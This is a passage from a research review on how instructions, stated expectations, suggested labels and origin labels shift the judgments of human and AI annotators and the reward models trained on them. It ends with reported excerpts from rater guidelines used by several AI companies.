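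Most of the weak hints in the economic games had no clear effect either, so the contrast with the economists' results is fairly small. The large effects came from asking participants for a favour, which Mummolo and Peterson never did. Even so, a bare statement of expectation moved several tasks in the economic games by a quarter of a standard deviation but didn't move the political ones.

Part of the reason is that the two teams measured different things. In the dictator game, someone who wants to help only has to move a slider in the direction the sentence names. In the welfare survey, each respondent saw only one recipient, but the hypothesis was about the difference between two groups of respondents. To help, they would have to realise that there was another version of the story, work out which version they had, and then adjust their answer in the right direction. De Quidt and colleagues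 also tested a difference, which was how much more effort people put in when paid by score. The weak hints could move it by only 0.07 standard deviations, about 11% of the effect.

This argument doesn't apply to the news experiment, because respondents there saw both options and could tell from the stated expectation which one to pick. Similarly, a rater who reads "our new model gives more careful answers, and it usually wins" would know to pick the careful answer. The respondents still didn't follow the expectation, which is the best evidence in this literature that a stated expectation doesn't always change a side-by-side choice. But people with a party allegiance usually know which news sources they like, having had years to decide. A rater comparing two defensible paragraphs about ibuprofen may have no opinion before starting the task.

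Inattention also weakened the hints. Without any help, 33% of respondents later picked the correct hypothesis from a list. An explicit statement of the hypothesis raised that share by only 19 points in the first news experiment and 14 in the rally experiment, so most people shown the statement either already knew the hypothesis or didn't take it in. If 19 people in 100 learned something from the statement, an average change of 1 percentage point in all respondents' choices could mean a change of about 5 points among those who learned from it. An average near zero is therefore compatible with a modest effect on attentive readers. In the economic games, about 65% of the representative panel failed a test of whether they had read a paragraph properly, compared with 10% of Mechanical Turk workers, and the attentive people in the panel responded significantly more to the hints.

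Some people guess a hypothesis without being told. Mummolo and Peterson identified respondents who had guessed the purpose of their first experiment, and checked whether these respondents gave answers that supported the hypothesis in the next one. The effect in the second experiment was 6 points larger for this group, though chance could easily produce such a difference. If the difference were real, and due entirely to respondents wanting to support the hypothesis, it would raise a typical effect of 18 points to about 21.

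### Do newer experiments agree?

Later work found a smaller effect for the favour wording, which had produced a large one before. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same sentence, asking people to take "a higher action" or a lower one. The participants were 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people from Prolific. The students saw the sentence in red and heard a recording of it. Compared with people who did not see the sentence, Mechanical Turk workers shifted by 0.15 standard deviations when asked to go higher and 0.08 when asked to go lower. On Prolific, the shift was 0.10 in each direction. Among the students, only the upward request had a visible effect, and it was borderline.

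These online shifts add up to between 0.20 and 0.23, about a third of the earlier 0.6. The researchers suggest that the shift may be smaller because the pool of workers has changed since 2016 and 2017, or because of the design or better quality controls. The wording may also matter, since "a higher action" is vaguer than "give more to the other participant", and a person deciding how much to pay for a lottery ticket might have to work out what the phrase means.

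Winichakul and colleagues also tried to fake results by pushing people up in one condition and down in the other. They couldn't make a real difference disappear. A charity normally received about $8.60 more from each student when donations were matched, and pushing the two conditions together only reduced this to $6.20. But in one comparison with no true difference, the same method created a statistically significant false one in both online samples. A small push is easy to ignore when one option is clearly better, but it can decide the result when the options are nearly equal and the sample is large. Preference datasets contain many nearly equal pairs.

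In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of 2,254 Prolific participants the hypothesis before a dictator game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes to a social group. The information changed what people thought the study was about, but not what they did or said. The moral dilemma resembles preference rating in that it asks for a judgment about a text. The dictator game was one of the most sensitive tasks in the earlier economic experiments, but a second team has now found no effect in it.

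*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. But the effects vary widely between studies. A new study's true effect would probably fall between −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift toward it. If the true effects follow a bell curve of that width, roughly a quarter of them are shifts away from the hypothesis.

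So Orne's idea that cues can backfire was plausible, but nobody can yet predict when they will. For a labelling project, this is worse than a known bias of 0.21, which one could subtract. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), however, concludes from recent evidence that the likely impact of such cues is limited and that good design usually deals with them. The paper is about economics experiments, where designers take care to conceal the hypothesis, use neutral wording and pay people for their real choices. A guideline writer who mentions which model usually wins is no longer concealing the hypothesis.

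### Does it matter what people believe about the AI?

In the experiments so far, participants were told what researchers expected of them. A hint about a model also describes what raters are judging, so it could change how they see the response. The best-known evidence for this is from Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Participants talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who believed the AI cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

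This result is closer to the painkiller case than any dictator game is, because a description changed people's verdict on an AI system. But it is hard to apply to raters who compare finished responses, for two reasons. First, it compares people who perceived a caring motive with people who didn't, and someone may perceive one because they already liked AI, whatever the description said. Second, the participants were in a conversation. A person who expects warmth may write warmer messages and get warmer replies, so two people who use the same system can end up judging different texts. Raters can't change finished responses this way. An experiment that attached different descriptions to identical, fixed responses would remove both problems.

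Raters also know that their answers will shape the AI. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested whether knowing this changes people's choices in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People who were told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals refused unfair offers more often, although each refusal cost them money. This was true even when they wouldn't play against the trained AI themselves. When they returned for another session and were told that their answers would no longer train an AI, they still refused more often than people who had never been told about training.

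Nobody in those experiments stated an expected result, so they don't directly test the effect of expectations. They do show that people treat training data as a chance to teach, and will answer differently from how they would act for themselves. Raters who know they are training a model may therefore have aims of their own, which could strengthen or counteract the effect of a hint. Told that "the careful model usually wins", a rater who thinks AI systems should be more careful might gladly go along, while one who finds chatbots preachy might mark the careful answer down to make a point.

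### What should strengthen or weaken the effect in preference rating?

None of these experiments used people who compare AI responses as a job, so any conclusion about such raters is an inference.

Being paid probably matters less than what the pay depends on. Mechanical Turk workers, who have approval ratings to protect, responded to hints in the economic games about as much as the representative panel did. People who made hypothetical choices also responded about as much as people who played for real money. But in one of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, offering workers $0.25 for the right answer shifted their responses by 14 points, while telling them the hypothesis alone had no detectable effect. Having to match gold pairs to keep working, as raters in the research-report project did, is probably a stronger incentive than a $0.25 bonus.

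Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect of a hint about what to expect. A survey respondent reads the hint once, in a study that takes a few minutes, and often forgets it before the end. A rater who studies guidelines, passes a test on them and then applies them for weeks is much less likely to miss it, which would remove the inattention that protected Mummolo and Peterson's surveys. But the rater also sees hundreds of responses and can form an independent view of how good the careful ones are. Research on repeated questions doesn't settle which effect is stronger. An influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little reason to worry about asking people the same thing before and after a treatment, but according to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, this conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. None of this work followed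 people through weeks of similar judgments. The refusals in Treiman's ultimatum games persisted, which suggests that people can keep answering in a certain way after their reason for doing so is gone.

The lack of personal contact should weaken the effect, since it removes the voice and face that mattered in the portrait studies. It can't eliminate the effect, because a written sentence was enough to change people's behavior in several of the economic games. Personal contact doesn't guarantee an effect. Winichakul and colleagues mention an experiment in which a professional actor delivered the instructions and tried, but failed, to get participants to contribute more or less money.

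There is little direct evidence that hints move ratings more when the choice is ambiguous, though most people would expect them to. In the economic games, hints had the most effect on tasks where people had to decide what would be fair, which has no agreed answer. But weak hints had no effect on how people split money between sooner and later, which has no right answer either. A better reason to worry about close pairs is that the same push changes more labels on them, even if unsure raters are no more suggestible than confident ones. Suppose raters' judgments of the painkiller pair vary in a bell curve, and a hint pushes each of them toward B by 0.13 standard deviations, the average gap in the economic games under the weak wording. If raters would otherwise split evenly, about 55 in 100 would now choose B. If 90 in 100 preferred A to begin with, 87 or 88 still would, so the hint would change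 about half as many labels.

Raters who lack the knowledge to judge a response may well be more suggestible, since they have the most reason to treat the hint as information. The experiments with stated hypotheses mostly exclude this motive, so their small average effects could understate the effect on these raters.

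## Do changed instructions alter labels and the models trained on them?

Survey researchers have known for decades that slightly different questions get different answers. For example, asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television gives a different result from asking whether it should "allow" it. People who label text for machine learning are also answering questions, and models learn from their answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the arrangement of the questions changes the labels, and whether that affects models trained on them.

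### Five layouts for the same tweets

The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, marking whether each one contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and only the arrangement of the two questions differed.

| Layout | Labelled as hate speech | Labelled as offensive |
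|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The rates differ by up to about 7 percentage points, although no layout indicated which answer the researchers wanted. Annotators marked tweets least often when both questions shared a screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice also marked fewer on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired.

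The researchers then used each set of labels to train BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, and repeated the training ten times to average out random variation. They tested the classifiers on 750 other tweets, with labels pooled from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on tweets that contain offensive language or hate speech with the success rate on tweets that don't. For offensive language, it ranged from 0.772, for the one-screen layout, to 0.802. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. The hate-speech classifier trained on labels from one of the layouts also needed more training data to perform acceptably.

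The classifiers did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as would be expected if each had learned labeling habits specific to its layout. They also agreed with each other more than the annotators had. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed at between 0.48 and 0.60, while the classifiers' predictions agreed at between 0.75 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

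Each layout had only three labels per tweet, so much of the disagreement between layouts was probably ordinary disagreement between people, which averages out in training. A tendency shared by most annotators in a layout would not average out, but measures of accuracy and agreement don't show how much of the gap in hate-speech labels carried over to the model's predictions. The experiment therefore gives firm evidence that presentation alters labels, but weaker evidence about how those altered labels affect the trained model.

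Bigger changes to a task can matter more. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, compared two ways of asking workers how two sentences are related, for instance as cause and result. Some workers inserted a linking word such as "consequently", and others wrote a question linking the sentences. The two methods led workers to favour different relations on the same 1,200 sentence pairs. A classifier trained on labels from one method performed worse on labels from the other method than on an unfamiliar kind of text. The methods used separately selected pools of 199 and 43 workers, so some of the difference may come from the workers themselves.

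In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had annotators from four demographic backgrounds mark the arguments in the same documents under four different sets of guidelines. How much the groups differed depended heavily on which guidelines they followed.

Task design also affects the labels that AI annotators give. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The models gave nearly the same labels when they repeated the task under one design, but their labels changed more when the design changed. The researchers then compared the models with people, using the model designs most similar to those the people had used. Across designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points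 for people and 4.6 for the models. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1.

The models' labels didn't always change in the same direction as people's. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by about 3. A developer who tests a guideline on human raters therefore can't assume that an AI judge will respond to it the same way. Reiter and colleagues didn't train classifiers on these labels, so the effect on a model trained on them is unknown.

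### Examples that annotators copy

Most guidelines include examples, and annotators can pick up unintended patterns from them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. They identified the most common wording in the examples in each set of instructions, then counted how often the workers had used it.

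On average, about 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it. In the part of a dataset about time that covered how long events last, all the examples in the instructions used the pattern "How long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. Workers could have asked for "the duration" or "how much time" instead. In a few datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

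A pattern might be common in both the examples and the collected questions simply because it suits the task. To check this, Parmar and colleagues removed the examples from the instructions for two of the datasets and collected new questions. The usual pattern became much less frequent, so the examples had been at least partly responsible for it.

The copying also affected models. The researchers took seven of the datasets and trained models only on the questions that followed the pattern. They used a smaller and a larger version of Google's language model T5 for six datasets, and a specialised model for the seventh, a set of numerical questions. With the smaller T5 on the six, the average score over all seven datasets was 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. When the models were trained on all the questions, this gap shrank from about 14 points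 to 4. The average gaps were smaller with the larger T5 in both cases. On the numerical questions, a gap of 44 points disappeared when training included both kinds, which suggests that the narrow training had caused it. Questions outside the pattern might also be harder for other reasons.

Preference raters don't write the responses, so they can't copy a phrase this way. But they could copy a pattern in which responses win. For instance, if the longer report won in most of the research-report project's practice pairs, raters might favor longer reports. Nobody appears to have tested whether preference raters pick up accidental patterns like this, but the question-writers did so from sets of only 6 to 19 examples, even though nobody required them to match the examples.

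### What happens when annotators see a suggested answer?

Showing annotators an answer and asking whether they agree is the most explicit way to tell them what to expect. Many projects now do this to save time, by having a language model propose labels for people to check.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 crowd workers. Their main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quotation, five workers chose any labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked without help. A second saw suggested labels under the quotation, a third saw the same suggestions and was told they came from AI, and a fourth saw them already highlighted. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, produced the suggestions.

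A majority of the five workers agreed with GPT-4's label 40% of the time without seeing its suggestions, and 81% to 87% of the time when they could see them, depending on the format. All five agreed with the suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time with highlighting. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller but still large effect, and a majority agreed with them 65% of the time.

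The shift was large enough to change a finding about why people made their vaccination decisions. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, which made it the rarest reason. With GPT-4's suggestions, workers applied it to 19, and it became one of the more common reasons.

Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. A developer who tells raters that the new model usually wins, and then uses their labels to evaluate it, could make the model look better in the same way.

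Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers with suggestions took at least as long per quotation as the others and did no worse on questions that tested whether they had understood the task. They also felt more confident. But some of the shift may have come from suggestions reminding workers of fitting labels that are easy to overlook in a long list. A rater who has to pick one of two responses can't overlook an option that way, so Schroeder and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much a suggestion would change a preference label.

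The suggestions were also far more specific than a sentence in a guideline. An annotator who reads that the careful model usually wins still has to work out which response is the careful one, and doesn't see the claim repeated on the screen for each pair.

### When do people reject a suggestion?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested when people catch a wrong suggestion, using a task with correct answers. Its 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the suggested figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

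The experiment randomly varied three things. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a clear difference. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong judged the remaining seven tables much as the others did.

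The result on effort has a parallel in preference labelling. If a project asks raters to write a justification only when they disagree with an expected answer, agreeing is easier, even for a rater who doesn't believe the expectation or care about pleasing the developer.

Among participants who had completed a survey about AI, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Other differences between these people could have contributed, since attitudes can't be randomly assigned. Still, the finding suggests that the same hint could have more influence on raters who already trust the system it favours.

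People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. This fits the idea that people lean on a suggestion when they lack the knowledge to judge for themselves. However, every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without them.

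In one table, however, only 21% of participants accepted the AI's suggested figure, even though it was correct. Recognising this required specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and without that knowledge the figure could look wrong. People therefore don't always defer to the AI on questions they don't understand.

### Labels about where a text came from

Preference raters may be given a hint about a response's origin, such as that it comes from the developer's newer model. Researchers have studied a similar situation by attaching true or false labels of origin to texts. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), workers chose between two texts, one written by a person and one by an AI system. When the texts had no labels, workers who had to guess which one was human did about as well as chance. When the texts were labelled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", workers'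 choices shifted towards the one labelled human, even when the labels were swapped.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose the AI's version of a literary passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written than when both versions were labeled correctly. Thirteen AI models given the same choice shifted by 34.3 points, so an AI judge that can see where a response came from may be more influenced by that information than a person.

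In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty reasoning, participants' evaluations averaged 3.90 when they believed the author was human, 3.14 when they believed it was AI, and 3.02 in the control group. The human label raised evaluations, but the AI label made no significant difference. These averages come from the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, so they may overstate the effect on a less attentive group.

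High reliability wouldn't reveal such an effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences between chatbot responses that contain adverts, with and without a label on the adverts. The researchers repeatedly split each set of preferences in half and compared the halves, which matched almost perfectly (0.975 with the label and 0.966 without, where 1 is a perfect match). A developer who saw only one of these figures could tell that the raters were consistent as a group, but not whether a label had influenced them all.

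These experiments are closer to preference rating than the tweets are, because people compare or evaluate whole texts. But telling people where a text came from isn't the same as telling them what result to expect. Someone who prefers human writing on principle can use the label to choose it. That preference gives raters no reason to choose between two AI responses, which is what they usually compare in RLHF, though they may have a similar preference for newer models or particular companies.

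### An experiment that followed the labels into a learned reward

None of the experiments described so far involved training a reward model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did train one in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they later revised and extended. They tried to change how people express preferences, then checked what an algorithm learned from the results. Every RLHF method assumes some rule that connects what people value to what they choose, and if people follow a different rule, the algorithm infers their values incorrectly. The researchers tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm already assumed, whereas the usual response is to look for a better rule.

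#### Two ways to judge a path

The researchers used a simple computer game about deliveries, in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a marker that ends the game. It loses 50 for some other events, such as hitting a sheep. The researchers first taught all participants these values, then showed them two short paths at a time and asked which was better.

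"Better" could mean at least two things. It could mean the path that earns more points along the way, a total the researchers call partial return. Or it could mean the path with better decisions, the one that gives up fewer of the points a perfect player could still have won. Regret is the number of points given up.

Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the marker, so driving straight there earns 50 − 10 = 40 points. On path L it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On path R it makes three moves towards the marker and finds nothing.

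- L earns −3 + 1 = −2 points so far, but the vehicle is now 13 moves away. The best possible total has fallen to −2 + 50 − 13 = 35, so its regret is 5.
- R earns −3 points so far, and the vehicle is 7 moves away. The best possible total is still −3 + 50 − 7 = 40, so its regret is 0.

Partial return favours L by 1 point, and regret favours R by 5. Both rules convert the difference into a probability with the same S-shaped formula as the Bradley-Terry model. If the points are entered into the formula unscaled, someone who follows partial return would choose L about 73% of the time, while someone who follows regret would choose R more than 99% of the time. An algorithm based on the wrong rule would infer the wrong value for coins.

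#### Three ways to influence the choice

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return displayed beside it, another saw each path's regret, and a control group saw neither. Each person answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers never told people to use the numbers.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, then asked for their preferences without showing any numbers. The preference question also differed between the groups. A follow-up used the same training but collected preferences in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

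The third experiment is the most relevant to written instructions because it changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The group meant to follow partial return read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The group meant to follow regret read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A follow-up added tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. This let the researchers distinguish regret from a third rule, which counts the points earned so far plus the prospects from wherever the vehicle ends up. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage the third rule, and kept the question about decision-making to encourage regret.

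| What changed | Rule the researchers aimed for | People (changed group / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
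| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Points plus prospects | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

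Displaying the numbers and training people had clear effects, but changing the question had only small ones. Of the three new wordings, only the one about immediate outcomes significantly moved choices towards its intended rule. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider prospects but significantly moved their choices towards regret. Someone who writes a question for raters can't be sure how they will interpret it, even in a game with known rules.

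The results for regret may have been weak because people in the control groups already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions, which left less room to influence them in that direction. In the spaceship game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired them.

The results from groups of 9 or 10 people warrant caution. Each person made dozens of choices, and the significance tests compare individual choices, so a couple of unusual people could strongly influence the result. The experiment with displayed numbers is the most reliable because it had about 40 people per group.

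#### What the algorithm learned

For each group, the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices, found the best way to play under that function, and scored this play by the real rules. They counted it as near-optimal if it got more than 90% of the way from random play to perfect play. They repeated this with training sets of many sizes and compared how often each group's choices led to near-optimal play.

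In most cases, systems trained on the influenced choices performed better than those trained on the control group's. This was true for both wordings in the simpler game, so changing a few words in the question appears to have affected the trained system's behaviour. This comparison is less precise than the comparison of the choices themselves, because the researchers judged it by looking at the curves and didn't test the differences for significance.

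How much people's choices changed was a poor predictor of how good the learned reward was. After people were trained on regret and switched to the new game, their choices hadn't measurably moved towards regret, yet the reward learned from them was better than the control group's. People trained on partial return followed that rule closely, but the learned reward was worse.

The researchers attribute that failure to the limits of what partial return can reveal, and the formula shows one such limit. The two paths in a pair have the same number of moves. If every move were worth 2 points more, both totals would rise equally and the predicted choices would stay the same, so the algorithm can't infer from them whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1. But the best way to play depends on the difference. If moves earn points, the vehicle should drive around forever instead of making its delivery.

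#### How far does this apply to chatbots?

The participants compared paths in a game, not chatbot responses. Both they and the researchers knew the true value of everything in the game, so the researchers could say with confidence that one learned reward was better than another. Answers to the painkiller question have no such known values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, which mostly removes the differences between their rules. They expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks.

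More importantly, they changed the criterion for choosing a path, for example by asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" No group read that one kind of path usually wins, or that the researchers expected people to prefer it. The displayed numbers come closest to a hint, because people who saw a higher number beside one path may have taken it for the expected answer. But the number accurately described the path and gave them a reason to choose it.

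The experiment shows that changing the instructions can alter preference labels and, through them, the learned reward. But we can't tell from it how large either effect would be if the instructions included a sentence about which response is likely to win.

### Has anyone told preference raters which response should win?

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) came close to testing whether changed instructions alter human labels in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, which is mainly about the biases of AI judges. To find out whether people had the same biases, they gave crowd workers pairs of answers from language models and added a false claim about which one was better.

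The 75 workers had long records of approved work on Mechanical Turk and passed a short qualification round. Each saw a question, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre, along with a reference answer and answers from "System A" and "System B". They had to choose the answer that was more coherent and fitted the reference better. They also saw a note below the answers with an invented figure: "85% of people believe that System A is better." Each worker judged 15 pairs twice, and the second time the note named the other system.

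On average, workers chose whichever system the note named, both times, for 47% of the pairs. Someone choosing at random would do this 25% of the time, and someone who always stuck to their own view of the answers never would. In a separate test without a note, where only the positions of the answers changed, workers chose the same position both times for at most 20% of the pairs.

As a rough estimate, suppose the answers in each pair were equally good and a worker's second choice didn't depend on the first. Following the note both times for 47% of pairs would then mean following it about 69% of the time (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.47). The weak hints in the economic games would move an evenly split choice only to about 55%.

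There are good reasons for a larger effect here. Unlike the hints in the economic games, a claim that 85% of people prefer an answer is evidence of its quality to a worker who believes it. Workers may also suspect that the requester will check their choices against the majority, in which case they can use the note to pick the safe answer. The note also appeared beside every pair, whereas a rater may have read a guideline days before making a choice.

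But merely naming a system also seems to have attracted some choices, perhaps from workers who were skimming. Other workers saw an irrelevant sentence in place of the note, such as "System B likes to eat apples and oranges", and chose the named system both times for 35% of the pairs. By the same rough calculation, they chose that system about 59% of the time. The claim about the majority may therefore account for only about half of the shift away from an even split.

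The AI judges that Koo and colleagues tested varied much more than people did. ChatGPT followed the note both times for 86% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so for none. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but they show that susceptibility to such a note can differ greatly between models.

This study is the closest thing to a direct test of outcome expectations among people who rate language-model responses. Unlike a labelling guideline, the note described what other people believed, not what the developer expected. Seeing the same pair again with the opposite claim may also have made some workers suspicious. Koo and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels.

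No known experiment has tested whether telling raters which response is likely to win changes the reward model trained on their labels. Such an experiment would give this statement to a random subset of preference raters and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Nor does any known study show whether one such sentence, read at the start of a job, would still influence a trained contractor weeks later.

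## What do real guidelines tell raters, and when is following them a distortion?

Companies rarely publish the instructions they give raters. The public record is a few research papers and some documents that leaked or reached reporters, mostly in 2025. Nearly all the instructions in them that steer raters are criterion instructions, which define what counts as better. A few passages also suggest to raters how the results should come out.

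### Two approaches in 2022

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they picked raters accordingly. Coyne reports that they compared applicants' judgments with their own and gave a "soft" rejection to anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts. Similarly, in an earlier OpenAI project in 2019, the researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. In a 2020 project on summarising text, they defined success as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

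Anthropic's researchers said they didn't aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They didn't filter workers by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

OpenAI's instruction to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" is vague, and Anthropic left even more to workers' judgment. Neither company's instructions, as Coyne quotes them, include a prediction about which response will win. But OpenAI applicants who knew they would be selected by how well they agreed with the researchers had a reason to consider which response the researchers would pick, as well as which one was better.

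### What later documents contain

Later guidelines can be book-length. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a 170-page Apple document, dated January 27, that reviewers use to judge an assistant's replies on truthfulness, harmfulness and other qualities. Meta's standards for chatbot behaviour run to more than 200 pages. They define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, according to a Reuters report quoted in Willison (2025), *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*.

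Two other documents are more useful here because reporters quoted their wording at length. Surge AI, a company that hires raters for developers, left an 83-page safety guide open to anyone with the link, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). Surge told the magazine that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although its last update was in July 2024. The other document comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose "tutors" rate the responses of its chatbot Grok. In Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, workers said that new tutors must review the document. It was still in use in early 2025, and xAI did not respond to questions about it.

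Only fragments of Google's instructions are known. TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI* reports that in 2023 Google told people rating its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, how much checking to do. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that manuals for contractors at Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, described where Bard was weak. Another source on Apple is Particle News's summary of a Politico report on how the company's guidelines changed in March 2025.

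| Company | Wording or reported content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Medical advice is "always prohibited/never allowed" | Criterion |
| Surge AI | People who mark as unsafe what they personally find fine "may well be misreading the rules" | Outcome expectation |
| xAI | "do not moralize, preach, or judge" | Criterion |
| xAI | The answer on whether racism can affect white people should be "a hard yes" | Criterion, for one question |
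| xAI | "wokeness has become a breeding ground for bias" | Closer to an outcome expectation |
| Google | "you do not need to perform a rigorous fact check" | Criterion, on how hard to look |
| Google | Bard has difficulty with complex questions | Outcome expectation, for anyone who also rates its answers |
| Apple | Prompts about Apple, its executives or its reputation are sensitive | Criterion |

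Surge's rule on medical advice shows how a criterion can influence labels without any instruction about expected outcomes. Both answers to the painkiller question give medical advice, so both break the rule. Under the guide, workers should instead use a disclaimer that declines to advise and sends the user to a healthcare professional. A rater who had to choose between A and B would probably pick B because it at least sends some people to a pharmacist, even if the rater knew that A was sound advice.

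In the other passage, Surge tells workers that an "unsafe" mark is probably a mistake if it goes against their own view, but doesn't explain what makes a response unsafe. The same introduction says that most of the changes let chatbots do "MORE than we allowed them to do before", so a worker could easily conclude that Surge expects fewer "unsafe" marks than it has been getting. The hint is mild and has an obvious defence, since workers are being told to trust their own judgment. But the introduction, as Inc. quotes it, has no matching warning against marking too little as unsafe.

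The two kinds of instruction are harder to separate in xAI's document. Telling tutors to look out for "woke ideology" sets a criterion, however disputable, because they can look for it in the text. Telling them to "be unbiased" also sets a criterion, but tutors have to decide what counts as bias. The instruction about woke ideology also gives them an expectation of where they are likely to find bias, so a tutor who is unsure whether a response is biased has a reason to suspect one political side more than the other.

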